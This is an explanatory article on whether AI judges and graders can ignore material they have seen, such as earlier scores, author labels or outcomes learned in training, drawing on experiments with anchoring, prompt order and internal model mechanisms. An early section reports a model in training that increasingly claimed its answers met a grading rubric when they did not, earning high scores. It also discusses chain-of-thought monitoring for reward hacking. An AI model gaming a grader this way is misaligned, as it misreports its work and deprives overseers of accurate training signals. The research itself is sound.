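# Whether AI graders and judges can disregard material they have already seen

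## What it means for an AI judge to disregard something

A language model is a program that learns from large bodies of text to produce text of its own. An AI judge is a language model that scores, ranks or labels a piece of work, such as an essay, computer code or a chatbot's answer. Often another language model wrote the work. Many organisations now use AI judges, and the practice has spread beyond AI companies. In 2026, leading economics journals adopted Refine.ink, an automated refereeing service, to check the technical quality of submissions (Popov, 2026, *Same Text, Different Filename*).

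An AI judge has sometimes read something that should not affect its verdict, such as the author's name or the score the same work received last time. Its operators can tell it to ignore that material, but it is far from obvious that it will then give the assessment it would have given without reading it. Courts face a similar difficulty when a witness says something inadmissible and the trial judge tells the jury to disregard it.

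*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI judge as a function. It takes the work, the criteria, a choice between assessing one item alone and comparing several, and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, a ranking or a label, possibly with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. Developers use such judges to measure model performance, produce labelled data, and improve models during training.

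A grader is a judge whose scores contribute to the reward in training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained makes many attempts at a task, the grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely, including any that the grader scored highly by mistake. A grader's errors therefore do more harm than those of a judge that only reports a score. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model trained on a judge's rubric scores that increasingly claimed its responses satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation was missing, and the judge could give those responses high scores.

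### How excluded material reaches the judge

A language model works only from what it learned in training and the text in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at one time. A judge's context window holds the criteria, the work being judged, and anything else the surrounding software has put there. Excluded material is anything in that window that must not count under the assessment's rules, whether it is false, irrelevant, or true but barred.

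Material that a judge should disregard can reach it without any tampering. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), which tests how earlier scores affect later ones, points out that some systems revise a draft several times and keep the last score attached to the new version, while others pass a label from one program to the next. A filename can include the name of an author or of the model that wrote the text. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error exposed the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, to the reward code in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview.

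The material a judge should disregard can also be part of the work it is grading. Software can easily remove a filename, but removing a claim from an essay changes the essay. In *OPD Before RL*, the claims of compliance were part of the responses. When the researchers regraded suspect responses, they therefore told the judge to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met.

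A disregard instruction is text telling the judge to ignore excluded material it can see. Kapetanovic and colleagues used one that ended with "Metadata MUST NOT influence your judgment." With such an instruction, the earlier score stays in the context window and the judge has more text to process.

### What counts as disregarding

People who claim that a judge disregarded something may mean only that its explanation does not mention the material, which is weak evidence that the material had no effect. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges tended to favour work labelled as human over work labelled as a language model's, yet their explanations almost never cited the label. An audit based on those explanations would have missed most of the bias. A mention does not prove influence either, since a judge could note an earlier score and still give the mark it would have given without it.

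A stricter standard requires the judge to give the same score with or without the material, with the instruction to disregard it present in both cases. A single verdict cannot show that a judge meets this standard, because that requires comparing scores from both cases.

Under the strictest standard, a judge disregards material only if its assessment matches the unexposed baseline, which is the assessment the same judge gives under its ordinary prompt, with no disregard instruction and without the excluded material ever having been in its context. A judge can fail this standard even if the material has no effect on it, because the disregard instruction can itself change the assessment. For example, an instruction to ignore earlier scores might make a judge more lenient or more cautious even when there are no earlier scores to ignore.

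The unexposed baseline can itself be wrong. Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish validity, which systematic error undermines, from reliability, which random error undermines, and a judge can lack both even if it never sees the excluded material. A match with the baseline shows only that the material and the instruction to disregard it had no net effect.

### Worthless material and informative material

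Some excluded material is worthless. If a researcher draws an "earlier score" at random, the number carries no information about the work, so following it can only make a judge less accurate.

Worthless material does not always affect an AI judge. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that safety judges did better when the prompt correctly explained an unfamiliar concept, and that they held up well when the explanation belonged to a different item. A random score may be more dangerous than an irrelevant paragraph because it looks just like evidence about the work being judged.

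Informative material is harder to deal with because ignoring it can make a verdict less accurate. An honest earlier score from a competent judge, for example, is evidence of the work's quality. A little arithmetic shows how much accuracy is lost by ignoring such a score, and why the rules may still require a judge to ignore it.

Suppose that a judge's own reading of an essay and an earlier score each miss the essay's true quality by a random error with variance *v*, and that the two errors are independent. If the judge obeys an instruction to disregard the earlier score, its score has error variance *v*, twice the *v*/2 it would have if it averaged the two. Now suppose that an editor averages the judge's score with the earlier one, believing that their errors are independent. If the judge disregarded the earlier score, the editor is right and the average has variance *v*/2. If the judge had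 already averaged in the earlier score, that score gets three quarters of the weight in the editor's average, and the variance is (9/16 + 1/16)*v*, or 5*v*/8. Using the earlier score therefore makes the judge's score more accurate but the editor's average less accurate.

Independence and fairness are both reasons to bar informative material. An author's reputation may well predict a paper's quality, but a journal that reviews blind deliberately gives up that information.

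Training supplies a third reason. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that a language model monitoring for reward hacking, or earning reward without doing the task as intended, performed much better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and outputs. Yet Anthropic generally avoids training against monitors that read the chain of thought, because supervising a model's reasoning in training could distort later evaluations of that model. The same text can therefore be legitimate evidence for one judgment and off limits for another. The training method in *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses one model in two separate calls for each attempt, first as a monitor that reads the chain of thought, and then to check the final answer without seeing the reasoning.

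A rule that bars useful material does some harm, so it needs a reason that outweighs that harm. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied only what a judge saw, across seven public benchmarks. On instruction following and question answering, a system's answers ended up worse than the originals when it revised them using feedback from a judge that had not seen the material they had to conform to.

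The same trade-off appears when the material is partly reliable. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, gave judges an incomplete record of which technical standards had replaced which. The judges then missed out-of-date citations that they caught when given only the texts. When warned that the record was incomplete, three of the four judges caught most of the citations they had missed, though the improvement was statistically significant for only two. The warning also brought back false alarms on items where the record had been right.

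### The two-by-two test

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines a judge as a function from an input to a score, and an unbiased judge as one whose expected score stays the same when only irrelevant attributes of the input change. To find out what an instruction to disregard material achieves, an experimenter needs to test the judge with and without the material, and in each case with and without the instruction.

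The word "expected" is needed because a judge can give the same text different scores on different calls. Popov called each judge 152 times for every combination of document and filename. On a ten-point scale, 95% of individual scores from GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, fell within roughly 0.3 points of the average for their combination. The filename's effect was typically 0.1 to 0.2 points, so one call per condition could easily have missed it.

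Let S stand for the mean score over many calls, x for the work, t for the excluded material and i for the disregard instruction. Then:

- exposure effect = S(x,t) − S(x), the change that the material causes when there is no disregard instruction;
- residual effect = S(x,t,i) − S(x,i), the change that the material causes when the instruction is present in both conditions;
- the instruction's own shift = S(x,i) − S(x), the change that the instruction causes with no material to ignore.

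The following scores are invented. Imagine an essay marked out of ten, with a low earlier score as the excluded material.

| | No disregard instruction | Disregard instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Material absent | S(x) = 7.0 | S(x,i) = 7.5 |
| Material present | S(x,t) = 6.0 | S(x,t,i) = 6.5 |

An experimenter who skips the top right cell sees the score fall from 7.0 to 6.0 on exposure and recover to 6.5 with the instruction, and could wrongly conclude that the instruction removed half the effect. The instruction also raises the score by half a point, to 7.5, when the judge has not seen an earlier score. The residual effect is therefore 6.5 − 7.5 = −1.0, the same as the exposure effect without the instruction. The instruction has made the judge more generous overall without reducing the earlier score's influence. Kapetanovic and colleagues found much the same pattern in a test of one model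 on one summarisation task.

The remaining distance from the unexposed baseline is the sum of the residual effect and the instruction's own shift, here −1.0 + 0.5 = −0.5. A score can therefore match the baseline by accident. If the instruction had raised every score by a full point, the exposed judge would have given 7.0, the same as the baseline, even though the earlier score was still lowering its mark by a point. The two effects might not cancel on another essay.

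An instruction to disregard something can also make a judge worse at telling answers apart, which a mean score would not reveal. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges compared pairs of answers under increasingly strict instructions not to reward citations for their own sake. The strictest instruction required a tie between equivalent answers. When the content was equivalent, the commercial judges stopped preferring the answer with citation-like wrapping and called ties, as intended. They also stayed at or above 93% accuracy when one answer was clearly wrong. However, a judge inclined towards ties could overlook a real difference in harder pairs, where both answers reached the right conclusion but one supported it more fully.

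Without an unexposed condition, even the direction of an effect can be unclear. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models score selections of story elements labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". Scores were higher under the "own" label, but that gap alone could mean that the models favoured themselves, were harsh towards others, or both. The researchers compared the labelled scores with blind ones and found both.

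### What an average can hide

Excluded material can change the verdicts on individual works even when its residual effect, averaged over many works, is zero. Suppose a judge passes or fails 100 essays, and the excluded material turns ten passes into fails and ten fails into passes. The pass rate stays the same, but twenty essays get the wrong result.

Real judges show this kind of cancellation. Popov compared a filename that attributed a document to "Chen" with one that attributed it to "Sergey". Across four documents, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored the Chen version only about 0.05 points lower on average, but the Chen version gained 0.24 points on an exam answer and lost 0.35 on a book extract. Because four documents are very few, Popov repeated the exercise with 90 texts written by language models. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, a constant preference for some labels over others accounted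 for only about 18% of the variation that the labels caused, and the rest depended on which text the label was attached to. For the other two judges, the constant preference accounted for about 63%.

These experiments tested exposure without an instruction to disregard the material, so they don't show what such an instruction would have done. They show why the residual effect needs to be calculated for each work, along with a count of the verdicts that change. Some verdicts will change by chance even when nothing has been added, because the judge's scores vary from call to call. The fair baseline for the count is the number of verdicts that change between two runs of the same judge on the same works, both with the instruction but without the excluded material.

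## How a language model processes an instruction to ignore

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called its representation. The model passes these representations through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta used in several of the studies below). In each layer, a step called attention adds information from other tokens to a token's representation. By the upper layers, the representation of the "4" in "earlier score: 4" can encode that it is a low score and what it refers to.

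Attention works by weighting. For a token *i*, the model computes a relevance value s(i,j) for every token *j* that *i* is allowed to read, and converts these values into weights that add up to one:

a(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σ exp(s(i,m)), where the sum runs over every token *m* that *i* may read.

Token *i* then receives a blend of information from those tokens, in proportion to the weights. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own weights.

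A model that generates text processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes the causal mask that enforces this. The mask sets the relevance of every later token to minus infinity, which makes that token's weight exactly zero.

An instruction to disregard material can only influence the relevance values that other tokens compute. If it lowers the material's relevance by 5, the material's weight relative to other tokens falls to about 1/150 of what it was. That may be enough in practice, but the instruction would need to have this effect in every attention head that matters. Unlike a mask, it also cannot reduce the weight to zero, because no finite relevance value does that.

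### Instruction first or instruction last

Suppose a judge's prompt contains an earlier score of 4, an essay, and an instruction to disregard the score. If the instruction comes first, the model can attend to it while building its representations of the score and the essay. The model could then encode the 4 as a number that does not count, though it is not guaranteed to do so.

If the instruction to ignore a score comes after both the score and the essay, the model has already encoded them, and the instruction cannot change those representations. It can affect only the tokens that follow, which make up the judge's reasoning and verdict. The model has to discount the score while generating those tokens. If the essay came after the score, the essay's representations may also contain information from the score, which the model would have to discount too.

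| Order in the prompt | Can the score affect how the model encodes the essay? | Can the instruction affect how the model encodes the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, score, essay | Yes | Yes |
| Instruction, essay, score | No | Yes |
| Score, essay, instruction | Yes | No |
| Essay, score, instruction | No | No |

In all four orders the verdict can draw on the earlier score directly.

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) showed with reading-comprehension questions that the order of a prompt can matter a great deal. Each of 21 models received a passage either before the question and its answer options or after them. Accuracy averaged 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last, which was hardly better than with no passage at all. The models could still recite the options, so they had not forgotten them. Accuracy fell because the models encoded the options before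 they reached the passage, and later tokens can draw on earlier representations but cannot update them. Models without a causal mask showed almost no gap.

Repeating the options after the passage, so that the second copy could attend to it, raised accuracy by 8.2 points. Asking for a chain of thought roughly halved the gap, since the reasoning comes after everything else and can attend to all of it. A judge that reasons before scoring likewise gets another chance to apply an instruction that came after the material.

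Ok and Lee's 21 models had at most 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found pronounced order effects in models below 32 billion parameters and almost none in models that reason at length before answering. The table above follows from the causal mask, so it holds for any model that has one, but an unfavourable order may affect a large reasoning judge much less.

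No published experiment appears to have compared placing a disregard instruction before the excluded material with placing it after. *MGAL* (2026), a test of how models handle long texts, varied the position of an ordinary task instruction and found that performance improved as the instruction got closer to the blank the model had to fill. That favours putting an instruction late, though the result may not apply to instructions to ignore material.

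The closest experiment moves the misleading material instead. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions that it otherwise almost never got wrong, and added a note recommending a wrong answer. A bare note ("The answer is B") caused the most errors when the model read it last. The error rate was 21.7% with the note after the options and 10.9% with the note in the system message, the standing instructions that open a prompt. When the note included a persuasive false argument, the pattern reversed, with 67.2% errors when the note came before the question and 40.4% when it came after the options. Moving the note between the system message and the top of the user's message, both of which come before the question, changed the error rate by only a few percentage points.

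An earlier score attached to an essay resembles the bare note, and an earlier review with reasons resembles the argued one. If Ni's result carried over to judges, the safest position for a score would be the worst for a reasoned review. It may well not carry over, because Ni tested only Qwen3.5-27B, on questions with right answers, and that model is easily swayed. Ni cites a study in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen's correct answers but under 1% of those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ni also cites work on AI judges by Sid-Ali (2026), in which a run of one-sided verdicts influenced later verdicts equally wherever it appeared in a long conversation.

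### A switch between context and stored knowledge

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) examines the internal workings of models told to ignore something in their prompt. Each prompt opened with a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", followed by an instruction either to ignore that context or to use only that context, and then a question about the same fact. In this example, a model passed only if it answered "Paris" under the first instruction and "London" under the second. The researchers trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B until it did this reliably.

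The researchers then ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction, and copied internal values from one run into the other to see where this changed the answer. Copying the output of attention at the last token in layers 12 to 16 was enough to flip the answer. The answer itself only became visible around layer 24. The model apparently selected which source to use and then retrieved the answer from it.

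A single direction in the model's internal space turned out to carry most of that choice. If *h* is the representation of the last token after layer 16 and *u* is a vector of length one pointing in the direction in question, the researchers replaced *h* with

h′ = (I − uuᵀ)h + c·u

The first term removes the component of *h* along *u* and leaves the rest unchanged. The second adds a fixed amount *c* along *u*, which was −6 for stored knowledge and +6 for the context. With *c* set by hand and no written instruction, the trained model got 83% of the pairs right, compared with 95% with the written instruction. The same direction also worked in the model without the special training, which got 73% right, clearly better than with the written instruction. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Google's Gemma-2 9B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. In models that did badly at the task, changing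 the instruction barely shifted *h* along the direction.

This is the best evidence that an instruction to ignore can have a specific internal effect. It also shows that the ignored statement is still there, since setting *c* to +6 brings "London" back.

A judge's task is harder for two reasons. First, the switch chooses between the context and what the model learned in training, but a judge must use the essay and disregard the earlier score, and both are in the context. Second, the model learned in training that Paris is the capital of France, but it has no stored score for a new essay. It has to work out the score it would have given without seeing the earlier one, while the earlier one is still in the context. The trained Llama model did much worse on arithmetic problems, where it had to calculate an answer, than on the facts it had practised on.

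### What stays in the model when a topic is forbidden

Two studies examine a simpler instruction, "do not mention X". Both are named after a psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear struggled not to.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B writing prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", covering 17 concepts. Some versions of the prompt added nothing, while others told the model to include the concept, not to mention it, or not to mention something unrelated. The researchers then trained linear probes on the model's internal representations to estimate whether the concept was present. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation and returns a value between 0 and 1.

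At layer 16, the probe values at the tokens associated with the concept averaged 0.90 when the prompt asked for the concept, 0.83 when it forbade the concept, and 0.26 when the concept was absent. The three conditions ranked in the same order in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B when the prompt forbade the concept by description ("a large white mammal living in arctic regions") without naming it.

The large gap between 0.83 and 0.26 is expected, because a prompt that forbids white bears contains the words "white bear" and the other prompt does not. The small gap between 0.90 and 0.83 is the more useful comparison for a judge, because the excluded material is already in its context. This gap suggests that forbidding a concept barely weakens its trace at the point where it appears in the text. At the last token of the prompt, however, where the model begins its answer, the trace of a forbidden concept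 peaked in the first few layers and then faded, while the trace of a requested concept stayed strong. This is consistent with the model retaining the forbidden material but using it less when writing.

Ramnauth and Scassellati expected the model to attend more to a forbidden concept than to a requested one, but on average it attended slightly less. Average attention to the concept also did not differ reliably between prompts that forbade it and prompts that forbade something unrelated. Some individual heads did attend more to forbidden concepts than to requested ones, most of all one in layer 14. The same head ranked first in the comparison with unrelated prohibitions, but that comparison used seven pairs of prompts. Its leading heads had p-values between 0.004 and 0.016, and a search through a thousand heads will produce several values that low by chance.

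The researchers also checked whether the concept leaked into the model's writing. The output named the concept 48% of the time when the prompt asked for it and never when the prompt forbade it. The zero may overstate how well the instruction worked, because the researchers excluded outputs that broke the rule from their analyses of suppression, and only 375 of 408 outputs remain in that condition. Outputs were slightly closer in meaning to the concept when the prompt forbade it (a similarity score of 0.285) than when the prompt left it out (0.273), and the paper treats this as a sign that the forbidden concept still shaped the text.

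The paper's control weakens that reading. When the prompt forbade something unrelated, such as flowers, the outputs were even closer to the original concept, at 0.297. Compared with forbidding something unrelated, then, forbidding the concept moved the text away from it. Prohibitions in general may have changed how the model wrote, much as an instruction to disregard something can shift a judge's scores even when there is nothing to ignore.

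Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested whether forbidding a word can make a language model more likely to produce it. They built ReboundBench, a set of 5,000 prompts that name a topic, forbid a word and then continue with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they measured the probability that the next word would be the forbidden one, and called a raised probability "rebound". Rebound was generally strongest when the intervening text was about the topic, weaker when the text was grammatical filler, and weakest when it repeated earlier content, although Qwen3-14B and Bloom-560M did not follow this order.

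Mann and colleagues measured "rebound" by comparing each probability of the forbidden word with its probability after the longest stretches of intervening text, when the prohibition was far away. Language models tend to give a recently used word a higher probability whatever the sentence around it, so some of the rebound may come from the word's recent appearance rather than from the "do not". Separating the two effects would require a prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it.

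The team also switched off the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. About 27% of the heads raised the probability of the forbidden word, 30% lowered it, and the rest had little effect. Between 15 and 20 heads accounted for most of the rebound. The strongest suppressing heads were around layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifying heads were in layers 12 to 17. Because switching a head off is an intervention, this is better evidence of cause than a probe provides, though it comes from only one model.

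GPT-OSS-20B was the exception, with little or no rebound. The researchers suggest this might be because it was trained on more synthetic data, but they did not test this. Size alone cannot explain the difference, because GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model with about as many parameters, showed some of the strongest rebound of the nine models.

### From not mentioning to not being influenced

Experiments like these require access to a model's internals, and researchers mostly run them on small models. Popov's judges, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, are commercial products that outsiders can test only through their answers. Since GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, the commercial judges may not behave like Llama-3.1-8B either.

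"Do not mention X" is easier to check than "do not let X affect your score". A model obeys the first instruction if X never appears in its output, which anyone can check by reading. *The Judge Who Never Admits* found that a label can sway a judge whose explanation leaves it out, so reading the output doesn't verify that a model obeyed the second.

A probe can detect a concept that has no effect on the verdict. Take a simplified judge whose preference for a high score is *u·h*, a weighted sum of the numbers in its final representation *h*, and suppose that the earlier score is stored along some other direction *w*. Increasing the stored score by *k* changes the preference by *k(u·w)*. If *u* and *w* are at right angles, this change is zero, even if a probe can read the earlier score perfectly. Real models have many layers in which information stored along one direction can feed into another,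 so the simplified case proves only that information can be detectable without influencing the verdict. Ramnauth and Scassellati accept that their evidence is correlational. To establish influence, an experimenter has to change the stored information and see whether the judge's score changes.

One experiment used an instruction closer to the kind a judge receives, but it measured only behaviour. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that the wording of a tool's description changed what models reported. Adding a line to the system prompt that told them to treat the wording as "cosmetic" did not remove the effect in two of four models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, which avoided the influence but meant it did not do the task in the usual way.

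### Where an anchor acts

For judges, the most relevant kind of excluded material is an anchor, a number or label seen beforehand that pulls a later judgment towards itself. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured how much an anchor contributes to a model's answer by removing parts of the prompt. The prompts had four fields: a scene (a roulette wheel, for example), a question asking whether some percentage is higher or lower than the anchor, a request for an estimate, and the anchor itself. Four fields have only 16 subsets, so the study could test them all. The anchor's contribution to a given answer, its Banzhaf value, is the average change in the answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to each of the eight subsets that lack it.

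In six small models, higher anchors mostly led to higher estimates, but the anchors' measured contributions often did not match this pattern. In GPT-Neo-125M, a high anchor regularly raised the estimate while its measured contribution went down. This can happen because the study averaged the contribution over all 101 candidate answers, from 0% to 100%, while the estimate depends only on how likely the candidates are relative to one another. For example, an anchor that raised the log-probability of every candidate by the same amount would have a large average contribution but leave the estimate unchanged. Valencia-Clavijo states that the method attributes influence to parts of the prompt and does not identify any mechanism inside the model.

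Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, did look inside. They took 100 questions with numerical answers, offered nine options for each, and put a sentence about a slot machine showing an irrelevant number in front. In a matched control prompt, a string of Xs of the same length replaced the number. Their measure was the model's preference for the correct option over the option equal to the anchor:

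m = logit(correct) − logit(anchor)

A logit is the raw value that a model gives an option before converting it to a probability. The anchor lowered *m* on average in all four models, which were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in its original form and in a version further trained to follow instructions.

To find where this happened, the researchers ranked parts of the network by their estimated effect on *m*. They then ran the control prompt again, kept the top-ranked parts as they were, and overwrote everything else with values from the anchored run. If *m* stayed close to its unanchored level, the parts they had kept accounted for most of the anchor's effect. Selecting connections between components worked much better than selecting whole components. Averaged over selections of different sizes, connections scored 0.92 to 0.97 and components 0.60 to 0.71, where 1 means full recovery. The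 anchor's effect is therefore hard to attribute to a few biased heads that an engineer could switch off. It runs through particular connections between components that also do other work.

Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their most important connections, and connections found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. The connections carried over less reliably between versions of a model. In the original Qwen2.5-7B, the top 5% of connections recovered 0.92 of the low anchor's effect, but a set of the same size taken from the instruction-following version recovered only 0.29. Further training had changed which connections mattered most, so a fix designed for one version of a judge might fail after the next update.

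Owusu and colleagues did not instruct their models to ignore the slot machine. Repeating their analysis with that instruction in both the anchored and the control prompts would show whether the instruction weakens the connections that carry the anchor, or leaves them intact and adds a correction later. A judge that relies on a later correction could correct too little or too much, and the size of the error could vary between essays.

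## Ignoring information in tasks other than grading

Researchers have tested whether models can ignore information when they solve maths problems, estimate quantities, forecast events and assess legal cases. Unlike essay marking, many of these tasks have a right answer, so researchers can check directly whether the unwanted information made the model's answer worse.

### Irrelevant sentences in maths problems

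In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school maths problems. The models, which OpenAI released in 2022, then solved fewer of them. They recovered part of the loss when the prompt included a line saying they could ignore irrelevant information. Those models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

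The instruction did not identify the irrelevant sentence, so the models had to find it themselves. A judge told to ignore an earlier score does not have to do this.

### Anchors in numerical estimates

For *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), Huang, Bie and colleagues wrote 100 questions that models were unlikely to have memorised, such as how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter. For 60 questions, they first asked the model whether the answer was higher or lower than a given figure, then asked for its estimate. For the other 40, they opened the prompt with an irrelevant number, as in "The slot machine stopped on 114." They generally asked each question 100 times in each condition.

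For the higher-or-lower questions, they compared estimates made after a high anchor with estimates made after a low one:

anchoring index = |median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

If anchors of 10 and 20 produce median estimates of 13 and 18, the index is 0.5. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if its index exceeded 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. For the irrelevant numbers, they counted an effect only if the change was significant and averaged more than 20% of the original answer.

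By these measures, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22% to 61% across 11 models. The two reasoning models had the lowest shares, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B at 22% and DeepSeek-R1 at 25%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, was next at 27%. With about 100 questions, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o differ by only two or three questions. The reasoning models also differ from the others in size and training, so the comparison is weak evidence that reasoning itself reduces anchoring.

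The researchers then tried several remedies on two small models. The table gives the percentage of questions that remained anchored.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B, higher-or-lower | Llama-3.1-8B, irrelevant number | Qwen2.5-7B, higher-or-lower | Qwen2.5-7B, irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 29.0 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| Telling the model to think carefully | 38.3 | 34.3 | 46.7 | 37.5 |
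| Adding helpful background facts | 43.3 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| Asking the model to rethink its answer | 36.7 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
| Further training on unanchored answers | 38.3 | 25.0 | 43.3 | 27.5 |
| Contrasting early and late layers (better of two settings) | 36.7 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| Setting independent criteria first | 19.0 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 50.0 |

None of these is a plain instruction to ignore the anchor. The last comes closest because, in effect, it has the model try to reconstruct the answer it would have given without seeing the anchor. The prompt has the model consider the question "How would I assess this if no reference value is provided?", write down its own criteria in up to 128 tokens, and then answer again.

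That remedy halved the share of anchored higher-or-lower questions in Llama and lowered it in Qwen, but the share for irrelevant numbers rose in both. This might be because the phrase "reference value" better describes a figure the model has just compared with the answer than the output of a slot machine. The two measures also differ, since the one for irrelevant numbers counts a large change in either direction and so does not establish that estimates moved towards the slot machine's number.

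Lou and Sun (2026) tested instructions to ignore an anchor. According to Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), they found that anchoring persisted in the stronger GPT models despite these instructions and despite chain-of-thought prompting. Jhang also cites AnchorBench (Borjigin et al., 2026), a benchmark that separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones.

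Jhang's own experiment used newer models and varied the stated source of the anchor. Each of 50 factual questions came with a number that was the true answer either multiplied or divided by 1.5. Some prompts attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and others attributed the same number to a reliable reference source. Telling a model that a number is random gives it a reason to ignore the number without instructing it to do so.

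Qwen3-8B, a small model running without extended reasoning, followed the supposedly random numbers almost completely, with an average index of about 0.95 on a logarithmic version of the scale above. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.04, and the effects were also small in GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But Jhang's preliminary screening indicated that GPT-6.1 Sol already knew many of the answers, and a model that knows an answer doesn't need to rely on an anchor. The screening did not flag Sonnet or gpt-oss-120b, so their small effects are better evidence that they resisted the anchors.

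These results changed considerably with the answer format. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index fell to 0.34 and gpt-oss-120b's rose to 0.20, so a remedy that works on one judge may make another worse.

### Knowledge from training

Forecasting researchers sometimes need a model to ignore information that comes from its training rather than the prompt. They want to test its forecasts on past events, because waiting for future ones can take years, but the model may have already read about the outcomes. The same problem arises when researchers test a model's market predictions on old data, where it is called look-ahead bias.

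Software can remove information from the context window by deleting the tokens that contain it. If a model learned the result of a past election in training, however, the result is stored in its weights, the parameters that stay the same from one prompt to the next, and deleting text from the prompt doesn't remove it. The result may also have affected much else that the model learned, since later articles about the candidates were written by people who knew it. There is therefore no simple way to get a baseline from the model without exposure to the result.

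In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two sets of yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. About 200 questions were settled before April 2024, the earliest date at which any of the models' training data ended. About 275 were settled after January 2025, the latest such date. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the models had managed this, they should have done about equally well on both sets.

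The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score:

B = (p − y)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The instruction closed 48% of the gap in scores between the older and newer questions. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress because these events appear so often in training data.

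Reasoning did not solve the problem. With the instruction in place, the remaining gap was 0.086 for the three reasoning models and 0.064 for the other six. When the researchers also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. An automated audit found no reference to events after the cutoff in 98.8% of the reasoning models' traces and 98.2% of the others', so models could evidently benefit from information about those events without mentioning it.

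The models sometimes mentioned what they remembered. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession and gave a probability of 100%. It had no outcome to recall when asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025, so it worked from a rate of about one signing a month. That rate implies a probability of 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. The model answered 67%, and no country signed.

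Li and colleagues checked in two ways whether the newer questions were simply harder. Early predictions by human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a much smaller gap than the models had. They also compared two models on questions settled in late 2024, after the reported end of GPT-5.1's training data but before that of DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek did better on these, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have known about.

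The 48% figure still needs some caution. A model that fully followed the instruction would be forecasting the older questions at most 15 months ahead and the newer ones more than two years ahead, which alone could make it do worse on the newer ones. The human scores do not rule this out, because people made those predictions soon after each question opened. The comparison between DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 avoids the problem, since both answered the same questions.

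The measured gap could also be too small if some models knew the outcomes of a few "new" questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's actual knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff.

### When the prompt reveals the outcome

Jhang tested a similar kind of forgetting with the outcome in the prompt instead of the weights. People who learn an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Jhang gave models 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and asked how likely each outcome was. In separate calls, Jhang told the models that one outcome had happened and asked how likely it would have seemed beforehand. Some of these prompts told the model to set the outcome aside and predict "from the situation alone".

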